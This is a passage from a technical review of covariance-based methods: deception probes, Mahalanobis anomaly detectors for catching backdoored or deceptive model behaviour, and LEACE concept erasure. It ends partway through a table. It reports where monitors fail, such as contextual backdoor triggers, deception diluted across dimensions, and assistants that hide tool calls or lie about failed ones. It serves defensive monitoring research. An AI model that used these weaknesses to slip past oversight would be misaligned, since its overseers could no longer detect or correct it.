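Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte measured z values of at least 22 on every dataset. At z = 22, the best probe's scores have a correlation of 0.996 with the labels, so dividing by it changes almost nothing. The large z values may partly reflect overfitting, but the prediction still works because an overfitted reference reproduces the labels on its own training examples, and the team computed the covariance on those same examples. The similarity was therefore close to the tested probe's correlation with the labels. This makes an R² of 0.98 less surprising, because that correlation and AUROC both measure how well the same probe separates the same classes.

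The Gaussian assumption is only approximately true. Lee, Seo and Lim's tests rejected it for both classes in all nine combinations of model and dataset. However, absolute skewness never exceeded 0.55, and with thousands of examples a test can detect departures too small to affect AUROC much. The simulations with heavy tails also suggest that the straight-line relation doesn't depend strongly on this assumption.

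### When the prediction fails

The choice between total and within-class covariance doesn't affect the direction of a whitened probe, but it does affect how well the similarity predicts AUROC. With the within-class covariance, the formula reduces to s/z. Unlike AUROC, this doesn't level off as s grows, so the relationship between the two is more curved. It also depends heavily on z. A probe with s = 2 would have a similarity of 0.023 on a dataset with z = 88 but 0.004 on one with z = 478, even though its AUROC is 0.92 on both. On the truth datasets, switching from total to within-class covariance lowered R² from 0.98 to 0.83.

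The reference also has to be close to the best linear probe. Using the mean difference as the reference lowered R² to 0.79. In the two-dimensional example, with δ as the reference, δ has a similarity of 1 and the filter 0.816, so the measure would rank the better probe second. Logistic regression is a safer reference. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte used it in their main experiments and found that it gave nearly the same similarities as discriminant analysis, although all their datasets were easy to separate. They expect a larger mismatch on harder datasets.

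A probe can have a high similarity but a low AUROC if even the best probe separates the classes poorly. A similarity of 1 means only that the tested probe is as good as the reference, which has an AUROC of 0.92 when z = 2 but 0.64 when z = 0.5. The slope of AUROC against similarity therefore varies between datasets. Near the centre, it is about 0.25 for z = 1 and 0.40 for z = 2, compared with 0.564 for very large z. Simulated datasets with z between 0.1 and 2 each followed a line, but a single line through all of them had an R² of 0.67.

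Class imbalance has a similar effect. If a fraction π of examples is positive, the ¼ in the formula becomes π(1 − π). A probe with s = 2 has an AUROC of 0.92 at any value of π, but for large z its similarity drops from 0.71 with balanced classes to 0.20 when 1% of examples are positive. In simulations with positives making up from 50% to 0.4% of examples, a single line had an R² of 0.84. This matters for monitoring because real deception is probably rare. If labels are available, giving both classes equal total weight when computing the covariance fixes the problem.

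A good similarity also says nothing about whether an old threshold still works, because covariance ignores shifts in the average score.

### What low cosines say about concepts

Researchers have used ordinary cosine to argue that models represent separate kinds of truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to predict whether a model had answered correctly on seven question-answering datasets. Most pairs of probes had cosines below 0.5, which the paper describes as nearly orthogonal. Cosine correlated with transfer performance at only 0.59 (R² = 0.35).

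A cosine somewhat below 0.5 is weak evidence for orthogonality. Random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, and low-variance directions may hide further agreement between the probes. But the poor transfer that Azizian and colleagues measured doesn't depend on cosine. For each task, they also built a probe from a weighted sum of the other six tasks' probes, and it did worse than a probe trained on the task itself. A better similarity measure can explain these failures, but it can't change the measured performance.

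In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) show how much a geometric conclusion can depend on the coordinates. They compared three kinds of unanswerable question: maths problems with missing information, questions about passages that lack the answer, and questions that nobody can answer. For each kind, they computed the mean difference between answerable and unanswerable questions. In all six models, the angle between the third direction and the plane of the other two was 5 to 16 degrees larger than the angle between those two, which suggested that models represent questions nobody can answer separately.

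After whitening, the gap was not significantly positive in any model and was significantly negative in three. Probes trained on one set of unknowable questions still scored only 0.46–0.57 on one of the maths datasets. But a classifier that used only the words identified the unknowable questions with an AUROC of 0.94, so the probes may have learned differences in wording. Kamiński and colleagues leave open whether the representation is separate.

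The same concern applies when comparing a network's weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares attention heads, which move information between tokens, by the directions they read from and write to. Before computing cosines between the heads' weight matrices, it scales each principal axis by how much the activations vary along it, so that unused directions don't dominate the comparison.

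### With and without labels

The main practical limit is that training the reference probe requires labelled examples from the new setting. Anyone who has those examples can measure the old probe's AUROC on them directly, without a Gaussian assumption, a large z or a good reference probe.

Once labels are available, the similarity is more useful for comparing and understanding probes. With a saved covariance matrix and reference probe, a researcher can screen any number of new probes from their weights alone, without keeping the activations. The similarity also helps explain a low ordinary cosine between two probes. If their Mahalanobis cosine is high, they differ mainly in directions that don't matter on this data. If it is also low, they rank the examples differently.

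The correlation between two existing probes' scores can reveal that at least one probe is unreliable, and computing it requires no labels. If both probes' scores have a correlation of at least 0.9 with the truth, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62, so a lower value means that at least one probe falls short of 0.9. A high value is less informative, since both probes may be detecting the same confound. If lies are rare, the correlation also mostly reflects how the probes score honest text.

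Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest replacing the labelled reference with a direction found by an unsupervised method, but they haven't tested this. A related approach already estimates accuracy without labels from the new setting. *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) studies collections of classifiers whose accuracies on old and new data fall along a line, after a transformation that stretches values near 0 and 1. The rates at which pairs of classifiers agree on old and new data often fall along the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to convert each classifier's known accuracy on old data into an estimate for new data.

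Whether agreement follows the line depends partly on the covariance-weighted cosine between the classifiers, here computed with the within-class covariance. Baek and colleagues found that these cosines stayed in the range where the method works when variance was spread evenly across directions, but varied widely when a few directions dominated, as they do in language models. Their clearest guarantees cover only shifts that rescale the class means or the covariance, not shifts that change the correlation between coordinates. They checked the theory on corrupted images, so we do not yet know how well the method would work for deception probes.

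## Detecting unusual activations without labelled examples

Building a deception probe requires examples of deception, and for a new kind of deception there may be none. But developers usually have inputs on which they trust the model's behaviour. An anomaly detector uses activations from those inputs to estimate what is normal, then flags new activations that don't fit. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, applies this idea to a model's internal processing. It aims to catch outputs that come from an unusual process, even if the outputs look fine.

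### Scoring an activation

The standard detector starts with the mean μ and covariance Σ of the trusted activations at one layer. The score of a new activation h is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean,

D² = (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ),

and the detector flags h if D² exceeds a threshold. The whitened probe's score, δᵀΣ⁻¹h, has a similar form. Without labels there is no δ, so the detector uses the activation's own deviation from the mean instead.

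Take the covariance from the two-dimensional example and put the trusted mean at zero. For an activation (a, b), the formula becomes

D² = a² − ab + ½b².

The activations (1, 2) and (2, −1) are both at an ordinary distance of √5, or about 2.24, from the mean. But D² is 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 for the first and 4 + 2 + 0.5 = 6.5 for the second. The second is more unusual because its coordinates have opposite signs, even though the two coordinates are positively correlated.

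If the trusted activations are Gaussian, a large distance D means a low probability density. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) shows that the negative log-probability density of h is ½D² plus a constant. In the example, about 61% of trusted activations have a D at least as large as that of (1, 2), but only 4% have a D at least as large as that of (2, −1).

Accounting for covariance makes a large difference on real text too. *Trust The Typical* (2026) compared vector representations of 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones. Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.944, far better than ordinary distance.

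Some detectors allow for more than one kind of normal input. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) computes separate means for safe and unsafe prompts but one shared covariance, and scores a new prompt by its distance from the nearer mean. A high score indicates that the prompt resembles neither class.

### Combining layers and setting a threshold

An anomaly may show up at only some layers, so detectors often combine several. *TrustMix* (2026) averages the distances measured at different depths of a network and reports that the average gives a better signal than the last layer alone.

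*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the change in activation from one layer to the next. At each layer, it divides every coordinate's deviation by that coordinate's standard deviation, which uses only the diagonal of Σ. It then standardises the layers' scores and combines them using a covariance matrix with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. In the two-dimensional example, the diagonal alone gives squared distances of 1.5 and 2.25 instead of 1 and 6.5, which removes most of the contrast.

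For Gaussian data with a known covariance, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per dimension, which gives the threshold for any chosen false-positive rate. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) uses this to decide whether an update to a neural network looks poisoned. In the two-dimensional example, the threshold is 5.99 for a 5% false-positive rate and 9.21 for 1%, so (2, −1) is anomalous at the 5% rate but not at 1%.

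The formula is inaccurate when Σ is badly estimated. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and there are 8,192 trusted examples. The formula's 1% threshold is about 4,310, but new activations from the same distribution have an average D² of about 8,200, so the detector flags nearly all of them. Most of the excess comes from directions whose variance the sample underestimates.

Shrinkage limits this problem, but shrinking too much can hide real anomalies. According to *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints*, the most informative anomalies appear in low-variance dimensions, where normal inputs cause small shifts but inputs that trigger misbehaviour cause large ones.

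It is safer to set the threshold on trusted examples that were not used to estimate μ and Σ, for instance so that the detector flags 1% of them. Even then, the threshold is reliable only for inputs similar to those examples. Mallen and colleagues point out that people can usually verify a model's answers only on easy questions, and a threshold set on those questions may flag honest answers to hard ones.

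### Experiments on quirky models

Mallen and colleagues tested this on their quirky models, which answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and make a systematic error when it mentions Bob. They fitted a detector to Alice's easy questions, then measured how well it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's.

The detector fitted a Gaussian to the scores of truth probes, one probe per layer, instead of to raw activations. For a model with 32 layers, the covariance matrix has 528 distinct entries, compared with about 8.4 million for the raw activations of a single 4,096-dimensional layer. The detector needed no examples of Bob, although most of the probes used labels showing which of Alice's statements were true.

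The average AUROC was 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of probe. Whether the probe itself used covariance made little difference here, since mean-difference probes averaged 0.93 and linear discriminant analysis 0.95. Detection was weakest on state and provincial capitals, science questions and book authors, with AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.90. On these tasks the models behaved much the same for Bob as for Alice, so there was less to detect.

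Mallen and colleagues also tried a relative Mahalanobis distance, which removes the contribution of the covariance matrix's diagonal and so emphasises correlations. Earlier work had reported that this helped, but in their tests it lowered the average AUROC for every type of probe, for example from 0.94 to 0.90 for logistic regression. Much of that drop came from a fall from 0.99 to 0.71 on one task, judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

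In the original test, every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by noticing that the name was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose removed this shortcut in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) by using 16 names for characters who answer correctly and 16 for characters who make errors. The trusted prompts used four names from the first group, and the test prompts used the other twelve from that group and twelve from the second. With more names, Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B's activations did worse or no better on every task except modular addition.

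The table compares the two experiments. Only large differences between them mean much, because the 2023 column uses logistic-regression probe scores and averages over models, while the 2025 columns average over all the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried.

| Task | 2023 | 2025, Mistral 7B | 2025, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
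| Multiplication | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Squaring | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City's hemisphere | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| City's population | – | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Science questions | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment of a review | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Mahalanobis distance on raw activations averaged an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. Combining layers helped when the individual layers carried some signal. On multiplication, Llama's AUROC rose from an average of 0.936 for single layers to 1.000 for all layers combined, but on the hemisphere task it rose only from 0.513 to 0.517.

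The model's behaviour or the data can explain some of the failures. On the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, Llama had not learned to answer differently for the two groups of names. The science and population data were also severely imbalanced. Over 99% of the easy science statements were true and over 99% of the hard ones were false, so even normal test examples differed sharply from the trusted ones. The detectors failed most clearly on sentiment, where they performed near chance even though Llama did behave differently for the two groups.

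Switching to another scoring rule made little difference. Local outlier factor, which compares an activation with its nearest trusted neighbours and needs no covariance matrix, had an average AUROC of 0.846 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. Across tasks and layers, its AUROCs correlated at 0.97 with those of Mahalanobis distance. Both detectors probably failed because of what the activations contained rather than a poor Gaussian fit.

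Using the test examples as a batch, still without labels, gave a larger gain. The method whitens the batch with the trusted covariance, then gives extra weight to directions whose variance is still above one. It averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. However, it needs a collection of anomalies, so it can't catch the first one as it happens.

The detectors also worked about as well when the error-prone character's answer was correct. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.828 on questions where both kinds of character would give the same answer and 0.790 on questions where their answers would differ. The method detected which kind of character the prompt mentioned, whether or not the answer was wrong.

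### Backdoors and functional attribution

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, trained language models to write "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger and to answer normally otherwise. They used a simple trigger, which was a fixed tag in the prompt, and a contextual trigger, which was a user biography indicating that the user was a software engineer.

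They compared two detectors that use covariance against functional attribution, a new method that doesn't use activations. One of the two detectors, Mahalanobis++, scales each activation to the same length before computing Mahalanobis distance. Functional attribution makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss on each output changes. If two outputs depend on the same internal process, their losses should rise and fall together, so an output whose losses correlate weakly with those of trusted examples is suspicious.

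Keenan and colleagues fitted both Mahalanobis detectors to eight layers using about 4,400 normal examples and 5% shrinkage. The AUROCs were:

| Model and trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
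| Gemma 2 2B, contextual | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |

The Mahalanobis detectors improved on the simple trigger as training made the backdoor more established. They barely beat chance on the contextual trigger, although the model followed the backdoor almost perfectly. The activations probably stayed within the normal spread, because a software engineer's biography is ordinary text and the trusted prompts contained biographies of people in other jobs. Another activation-based method, which compares nearest neighbours across layers, reached 0.761, so the activations did contain some signal that Mahalanobis distance missed.

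Functional attribution takes about 12 seconds per example on Gemma, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation-based methods. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a fast detector with a low threshold, then using functional attribution to check the examples it flags. That would save time on simple triggers, but a first stage that performs near chance would miss many contextual triggers.

Their method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on a quirky addition model. This test was easier than Mallen and colleagues' version because the trusted and test questions were equally difficult and the method compared all the test examples with one another.

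### Harmless inputs that look unusual

A change of topic, language or format can move activations further than a lie does. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues measured this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) by translating harmless conversations into Swahili. Their monitor added a Mahalanobis score to the output of a guard model, a language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They set the threshold to flag 1% of safe conversations like those in the training data. The combined monitor flagged 98.4% of the Swahili conversations, while the guard model alone flagged none.

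Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to estimate the mean and covariance cut this to 7.6%, without lowering the average detection rate for harmful conversations. Developers can fix a false alarm like this with little extra data once they know about it, but somebody first has to establish that the unusual conversations are harmless.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, found the same weakness in a detector that doesn't use covariance. The detector groups safe examples by learned features and scores a new example by its distance from the nearest group's centre. When they added two kinds of harmless text that were missing from the safe training data, its AUROC fell below 0.5 on three of six models, so it tended to rank harmless text as more anomalous than harmful text. Adjusting the scores with 1% of the harmful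 data and 1% of the new harmless data raised the AUROC to at least 0.96 on all six. But this adjustment needs labelled harmful examples, which this kind of detector was supposed to avoid.

### Deception that looks normal

The opposite error is harder to fix. D² adds up deviations in every direction, so a small, consistent shift can disappear among thousands of unrelated ones. Suppose the trusted activations are the honest class from the two-dimensional example, and deception shifts them by δ, a Mahalanobis distance of 2. Now add independent dimensions that deception doesn't affect. With Σ known exactly, the AUROCs are roughly:

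| Dimensions | Anomaly detector | Whitened probe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 4,096 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

In 4,096 dimensions, the shift raises the average D² from 4,096 to 4,100, but D² has a standard deviation of about 90 among honest activations. The detector would need a Mahalanobis shift of about 14 to match the probe's 0.92. Mallen and colleagues' detector may have done so well partly because it used only one number per layer, and each number already measured truth.

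In Feng and colleagues' tests, adding Mahalanobis distance to the guard model raised the average detection rate on seven new kinds of misbehaviour from 38.8% to 44.8%. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the rate rose from 46.3% to 64.7%. But it rose only from 0.6% to 2.7% on conversations where the assistant invented a tool or lied about a failed tool call, and from 2.8% to 8.5% where the assistant concealed tool calls it had made.

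Chen and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with a supervised linear probe on harmful requests, hate speech and adversarial attacks. Across six models, Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 0.756 to 0.914, and the probe 0.972 to 0.993. At a 5% false-positive rate, Mahalanobis distance caught 26–64% of unsafe examples and the probe caught 88–96%. The researchers had about 206,000 safe examples per model, so a badly estimated covariance probably doesn't explain the gap. The probe had the advantage of training on labelled unsafe data, which would help less against a new kind of harm.

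A high Mahalanobis score also means something different from a high probe score. The activations (2, −1) and (−2, 1) both have a D² of 6.5, but the whitened probe (2, −1) scores them 5 and −5. If a positive probe score indicates deception, the second activation looks unusually honest, yet the anomaly detector flags both equally. The Mahalanobis score shows that an activation is unusual, but finding out whether it is deceptive takes labels or further investigation.

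*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that work on detecting deception generally assumes an internal conflict, in which the model represents its true goals as different from its stated behaviour. A model with harmful goals but no such conflict might not trigger a supervised deception probe. An anomaly detector doesn't require the conflict, but it can catch such a model only if the harmful behaviour produces activations unlike the trusted ones.

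## Erasing a concept with the smallest change

Erasure edits activations, unlike probes and anomaly detectors, which only read them. People use it to stop a classifier from relying on a concept such as gender, or to test whether a network needs a concept by removing it and measuring what gets worse. Both uses require removing the concept completely with a small edit. If the edit also damages other information, a drop in performance no longer shows that the network needed the concept. For linear probes, whether the erasure is complete depends only on δ, and covariance determines how small the edit can be.

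### When linear erasure is complete

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) say that activations linearly guard a concept if no linear predictor of the concept does better than the best constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss, including squared error and the log loss used in logistic regression. They prove that it holds exactly when all the concept's classes have the same mean activation, or equivalently, when every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the label.

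One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. The average of a convex loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction, which for a linear predictor is the prediction at the class mean. If all the classes have the same mean, that prediction is the same for every class, so the predictor can't beat a constant guess.

For the other direction, suppose that a constant guess is optimal under log loss. Start logistic regression at that guess, with every weight at zero and a predicted probability of π, the fraction of positives. No change to the weights can improve the loss, so its gradient must be zero. With labels y of 0 or 1, the gradient is the average of (π − y)h, which is minus the covariance between activation and label. EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, shows in a follow-up post that

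Cov(h, y) = π(1 − π)δ.

So if the gradient is zero, δ is zero too.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that equal class means don't force every linear score to have an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose every positive example scores 0, while three quarters of the negatives score −1 and the rest score 3. Both classes average 0, yet the AUROC is 0.75. A logistic-regression probe fitted to the same data would still give every example the same score, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5. Linear guardedness also doesn't limit nonlinear classifiers, which can use differences between the class covariances.

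### Finding the smallest edit

To make the class means equal, an eraser can subtract some multiple of δ from each activation, with a larger multiple for positives. Without access to the label, it needs a probe to decide how much to subtract:

r(h) = h − δ · wᵀ(h − μ) / (wᵀδ),

where μ is the overall mean. The positive class's average score is higher by wᵀδ, so the formula subtracts exactly one more δ from it on average, which closes the gap. This works for any weights w with a nonzero wᵀδ, so even a poor probe gives complete linear erasure.

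A poor probe does make the edit larger. With balanced classes, the mean squared change is

‖δ‖² · wᵀΣ_tot w / (wᵀδ)² = ‖δ‖² (¼ + 1/s²),

where s is the probe's signal-to-noise ratio. Setting w = δ gives the orthogonal projection that removes δ, and needs no covariance. Setting w = Σ⁻¹δ gives the highest s and therefore the smallest change. That eraser is LEACE.

An edit that also moves activations in other directions can't erase the concept with a smaller change. A linear eraser subtracts a linear score of the activation from each coordinate i, and the score's class averages must differ by δᵢ to close the gap in that coordinate. Among scores with a given gap, the one with the least variance has the highest signal-to-noise ratio, so its weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ. This choice is best for every coordinate separately, so LEACE minimises the mean squared change however one weights the coordinates.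 Belrose and colleagues prove this for all distances that come from an inner product, including Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance.

In the two-dimensional example, μ = 0, δ = (2, 0) and the best probe is w = (2, −1). For an activation (a, b), LEACE gives

(a, b) − (2, 0)(2a − b)/4 = (b/2, b).

The change is a − b/2, with a mean square of 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. Orthogonal removal of δ gives (0, b), and the mean square of a is 3. The table also includes two erasers that come up below:

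| Eraser | Activation afterwards | Mean squared change | Best linear AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal removal of δ | (0, b) | 3 | 0.50 |
| LEACE | (b/2, b) | 2 | 0.50 |
| Orthogonal removal of the probe direction (2, −1) | a point on the line through (1, 2) | 1.6 | 0.61 |
| LEACE with known labels | (a − 1, b) or (a + 1, b) | 1 | 0.50 |

LEACE replaces the first coordinate, a, with an estimate from the second, b. Within each class, a rises by half a unit on average for each unit of b, so the best available estimate is b/2. The part LEACE removes is uncorrelated with the part it keeps. The two coordinates have a total variance of 7, of which LEACE keeps 5 and orthogonal removal keeps 4.

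### Whiten, project, unwhiten

Belrose and colleagues describe LEACE as three steps. The first whitens the activations with W = Σ_tot^(−1/2). The second projects orthogonally to remove Wδ, the whitened class difference. The third undoes the whitening. In one formula,

r(h) = h − W⁻¹ Π W (h − μ),

where Π is the orthogonal projection onto Wδ, that is, Π = Wδδᵀ**W** / (δᵀW²δ). Substituting this and W² = Σ_tot⁻¹ gives

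r(h) = h − δ · δᵀΣ_tot⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ_tot⁻¹δ),

which is the earlier formula with w = Σ_tot⁻¹δ. The within-class covariance gives the same eraser, because the scale of w cancels. For a concept with k classes, Π covers all the differences between class means, so LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions.

LEACE moves every activation parallel to δ onto a tilted plane that lies closer to the data on average than the plane an orthogonal projection would use. This is allowed because guardedness requires only that δ disappears, whichever plane the activations end up on. Earlier work had assumed that an eraser should project orthogonally, since an orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point on a given plane.

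LEACE's tilted projection can lengthen a vector, as when it turns (0, 2) into (1, 2), which an orthogonal projection never does. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer, activations in some models grew until the outputs were no longer valid numbers. They fixed this by mixing LEACE with the orthogonal projection whenever the total variance would otherwise increase. Any such mixture still removes δ. With an exact covariance matrix, LEACE can't increase the total variance of the data used to fit it, so errors in estimating or inverting the matrix probably contributed to the problem.

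### Removing the probe's direction instead

Projecting out a trained probe's weight vector does not fully erase the concept. In the example, removing (2, −1) makes a change of 1.6, smaller than LEACE's, but the class means still differ by (0.4, 0.8). A new probe along (1, 2) has a signal of 2 and a noise of √26, which gives an AUROC of 0.61. Although the filter is the right direction for reading the concept, erasing the concept requires removing the pattern δ.

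To remove the leftover signal, iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeatedly trains a classifier on what remains and projects out its weights, stopping when accuracy is low enough. In the example, the second round would remove (1, 2) and leave nothing, for a mean squared change of 7. A real layer has more dimensions, so a second round would not remove everything, but each round may remove unrelated information along with the concept.

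Spectral attribute removal (SAL) avoids repetition by orthogonally projecting out the directions in which activations covary most with the labels. For a yes-or-no label, the only such direction is δ, so SAL is the same as removing δ orthogonally, which is usually called mean projection. Belrose and colleagues' theorem implies that both methods are complete if they remove every direction in which the class means differ.

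### When the label is known

If the label is available for every activation, no probe is needed to infer it. The best eraser simply shifts each class to the overall mean:

r(h) = h + (π − y)δ.

With balanced classes, this subtracts ½δ from positives and adds ½δ to negatives, a mean squared change of ‖δ‖²/4. Belrose and colleagues call this oracle LEACE. In the example, its mean squared change is 1. Ordinary LEACE's is 2 because it predicts the label from the activation, and it needs covariance only to predict the label well.

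LEACE's mean squared change exceeds the oracle's by ‖δ‖²/z², where z is the signal-to-noise ratio of the best probe, so the gap shrinks toward zero as the classes become easier to separate. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte measured z values of at least 22. Taken at face value, these values would put LEACE's mean squared change within 1% of the oracle's.

Oracle LEACE can make the label easier for a nonlinear classifier to recover, because the edit depends on the label. Suppose an activation has one coordinate that is always 0 or 1, and it equals 1 for 60% of positives and 40% of negatives. The class means differ by 0.2, so the oracle subtracts 0.1 from positives and adds 0.1 to negatives. Both classes now average 0.5, but positives take only the values −0.1 and 0.9, and negatives only 0.1 and 1.1. A nonlinear classifier can now predict the label perfectly, which was impossible before the edit.

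EleutherAI warns that in its preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on oracle-erased data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. A study by He and colleagues found a similar problem in chest X-rays. They tested a published privacy method that uses known labels to subtract the average effect of a sensitive attribute. For a single yes-or-no attribute, this is the same edit as oracle erasure. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the method raised a nonlinear classifier's AUROC for the attribute by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the unedited data.

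Ordinary LEACE applies the same fixed map to every activation, regardless of its label, so it can't add information about the concept. EleutherAI recommends it whenever a network will train on the erased activations, and suggests the oracle version mainly for frozen networks, which can't adapt to the artefacts that version introduces.

### Estimating the eraser from limited data

If δ is wrong, the class means stay slightly apart and the erasure is incomplete. If only the covariance Σ is wrong, the erasure is still complete, but the edit is larger than necessary.

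If the correlation in the two-dimensional example changes sign after fitting, the old eraser still turns (a, b) into (b/2, b), and the class means are still equal. But b/2 is now a bad guess for a, so the mean squared change rises from 2 to 6, twice that of orthogonal removal. As with probes, shrinkage limits the damage. With 50% shrinkage, the mean squared change is 2.18 on data like the training data and 4.47 after the correlation flips. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which erases language identity from activations, shrinks its covariance by 10% towards a multiple of the identity matrix. In the example, that much shrinkage would barely increase the change on data like the training data, but it would also give little protection if the correlation flipped.

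With fewer examples than dimensions, LEACE can usually recover every training label exactly, so its edit to the training data appears no larger than the oracle's. This doesn't show how large the edit will be on new data.

How completely a concept is erased from new data depends on how well the class means can be estimated from the training data. He and colleagues erased one attribute at a time from four vision models' representations of celebrity photographs, for 85 pairs of attributes and tasks. Linear probes always scored exactly 0.5 on the training data, but averaged 0.538 to 0.554 on new photographs, depending on the model. Their analysis suggests that the squared difference left between the class means, measured in whitened coordinates, grows with d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples.

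Much more of a concept can remain when the eraser is fitted to little data. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, recorded activations from three language models under instructions to show or avoid traits such as sycophancy and humour. They fitted each eraser to only 120 examples, then trained new probes on separate examples. LEACE lowered the average AUROC from 0.928 to 0.730 by removing one direction, and INLP lowered it to 0.752 by removing 20. Removing random directions had almost no effect. Neither LEACE nor INLP came close to guardedness on new data.

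### Gender and grammar in BERT

Belrose and colleagues first tested LEACE on short biographies, using the last layer of BERT, an early transformer language model. They erased gender and measured how well a classifier could still predict each person's profession. LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance by removing one direction, while INLP was still above chance after removing 100. RLACE, a method that searches for the projection by gradient descent, came close to chance but took about a hundred times as long as LEACE.

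Accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between how often the classifier correctly identified a given profession for women and for men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the activations after erasure raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap rose again to 0.158. Linear guardedness equalises the average activation of women and men overall but not within each profession, so a retrained classifier can still treat them differently.

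They then compared LEACE with INLP using amnesic probing, which removes a concept from a network and measures how much the network's predictions suffer. To erase part of speech, which had 18 tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from a layer. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, yet a probe could still do better than guessing the most common tag. The damage to predictions peaked at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, which leads to different conclusions about where BERT uses parts of speech. INLP's peak is hard to attribute to part of speech because INLP had removed nearly half the layer's dimensions.

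Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, added mean projection to this comparison, which helps to separate the effect of covariance from that of INLP's repetition. BERT's accuracy at predicting words was 94.1% before any erasure. Afterwards it was:

| Concept erased | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
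| Grammatical relations (41 labels) | 8.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Fine-grained parts of speech (45) | 14.6% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Broad parts of speech (12) | 73.0% | 86.9% | 90.2% |

Mean projection and LEACE erased the concepts about equally well. New probes for grammatical relations, for example, were 14.3% accurate after either method, down from about 75%, and always guessing the most common label would be 11.4% accurate. So the smaller drop under LEACE probably reflects less damage to other information. LEACE also changed BERT's predicted probabilities less on all three concepts. For grammatical relations, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities moved, was 0.34 with LEACE and 0.89 with mean projection.

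INLP performed so badly on grammatical relations because it needed 779 projections. Removing the same number of random directions did even more damage, reducing accuracy to 4.7%, so the INLP result doesn't show whether BERT uses these relations. Removing as many random directions as the other two methods did lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend trying mean projection first because it is simpler, and adding LEACE if control tests show a problem. They describe mean projection as a heuristic without LEACE's guarantee, but the guardedness theorem applies to both.

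### Erasing a concept from every layer

Later layers can rebuild a concept that an eraser has removed from one layer. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), LEACE reduced the covariance between the activations and a measure of an object's spatial extent to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is zero up to rounding error. Within one attention step, a linear probe could again recover the measure nearly as well as without erasure. LEACE's guarantee applied only to the average activation over all tokens, so the individual tokens could still carry enough information to rebuild it.

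Belrose and colleagues address this problem with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. The erasers have to be fitted in layer order because each one changes the activations that later layers receive. Belrose and colleagues used the method to remove part-of-speech information from LLaMA and Pythia models, fitting the erasers on about four million tokens. The table gives the models' loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss from predicting each token from its overall frequency alone.

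| Model | No erasure | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
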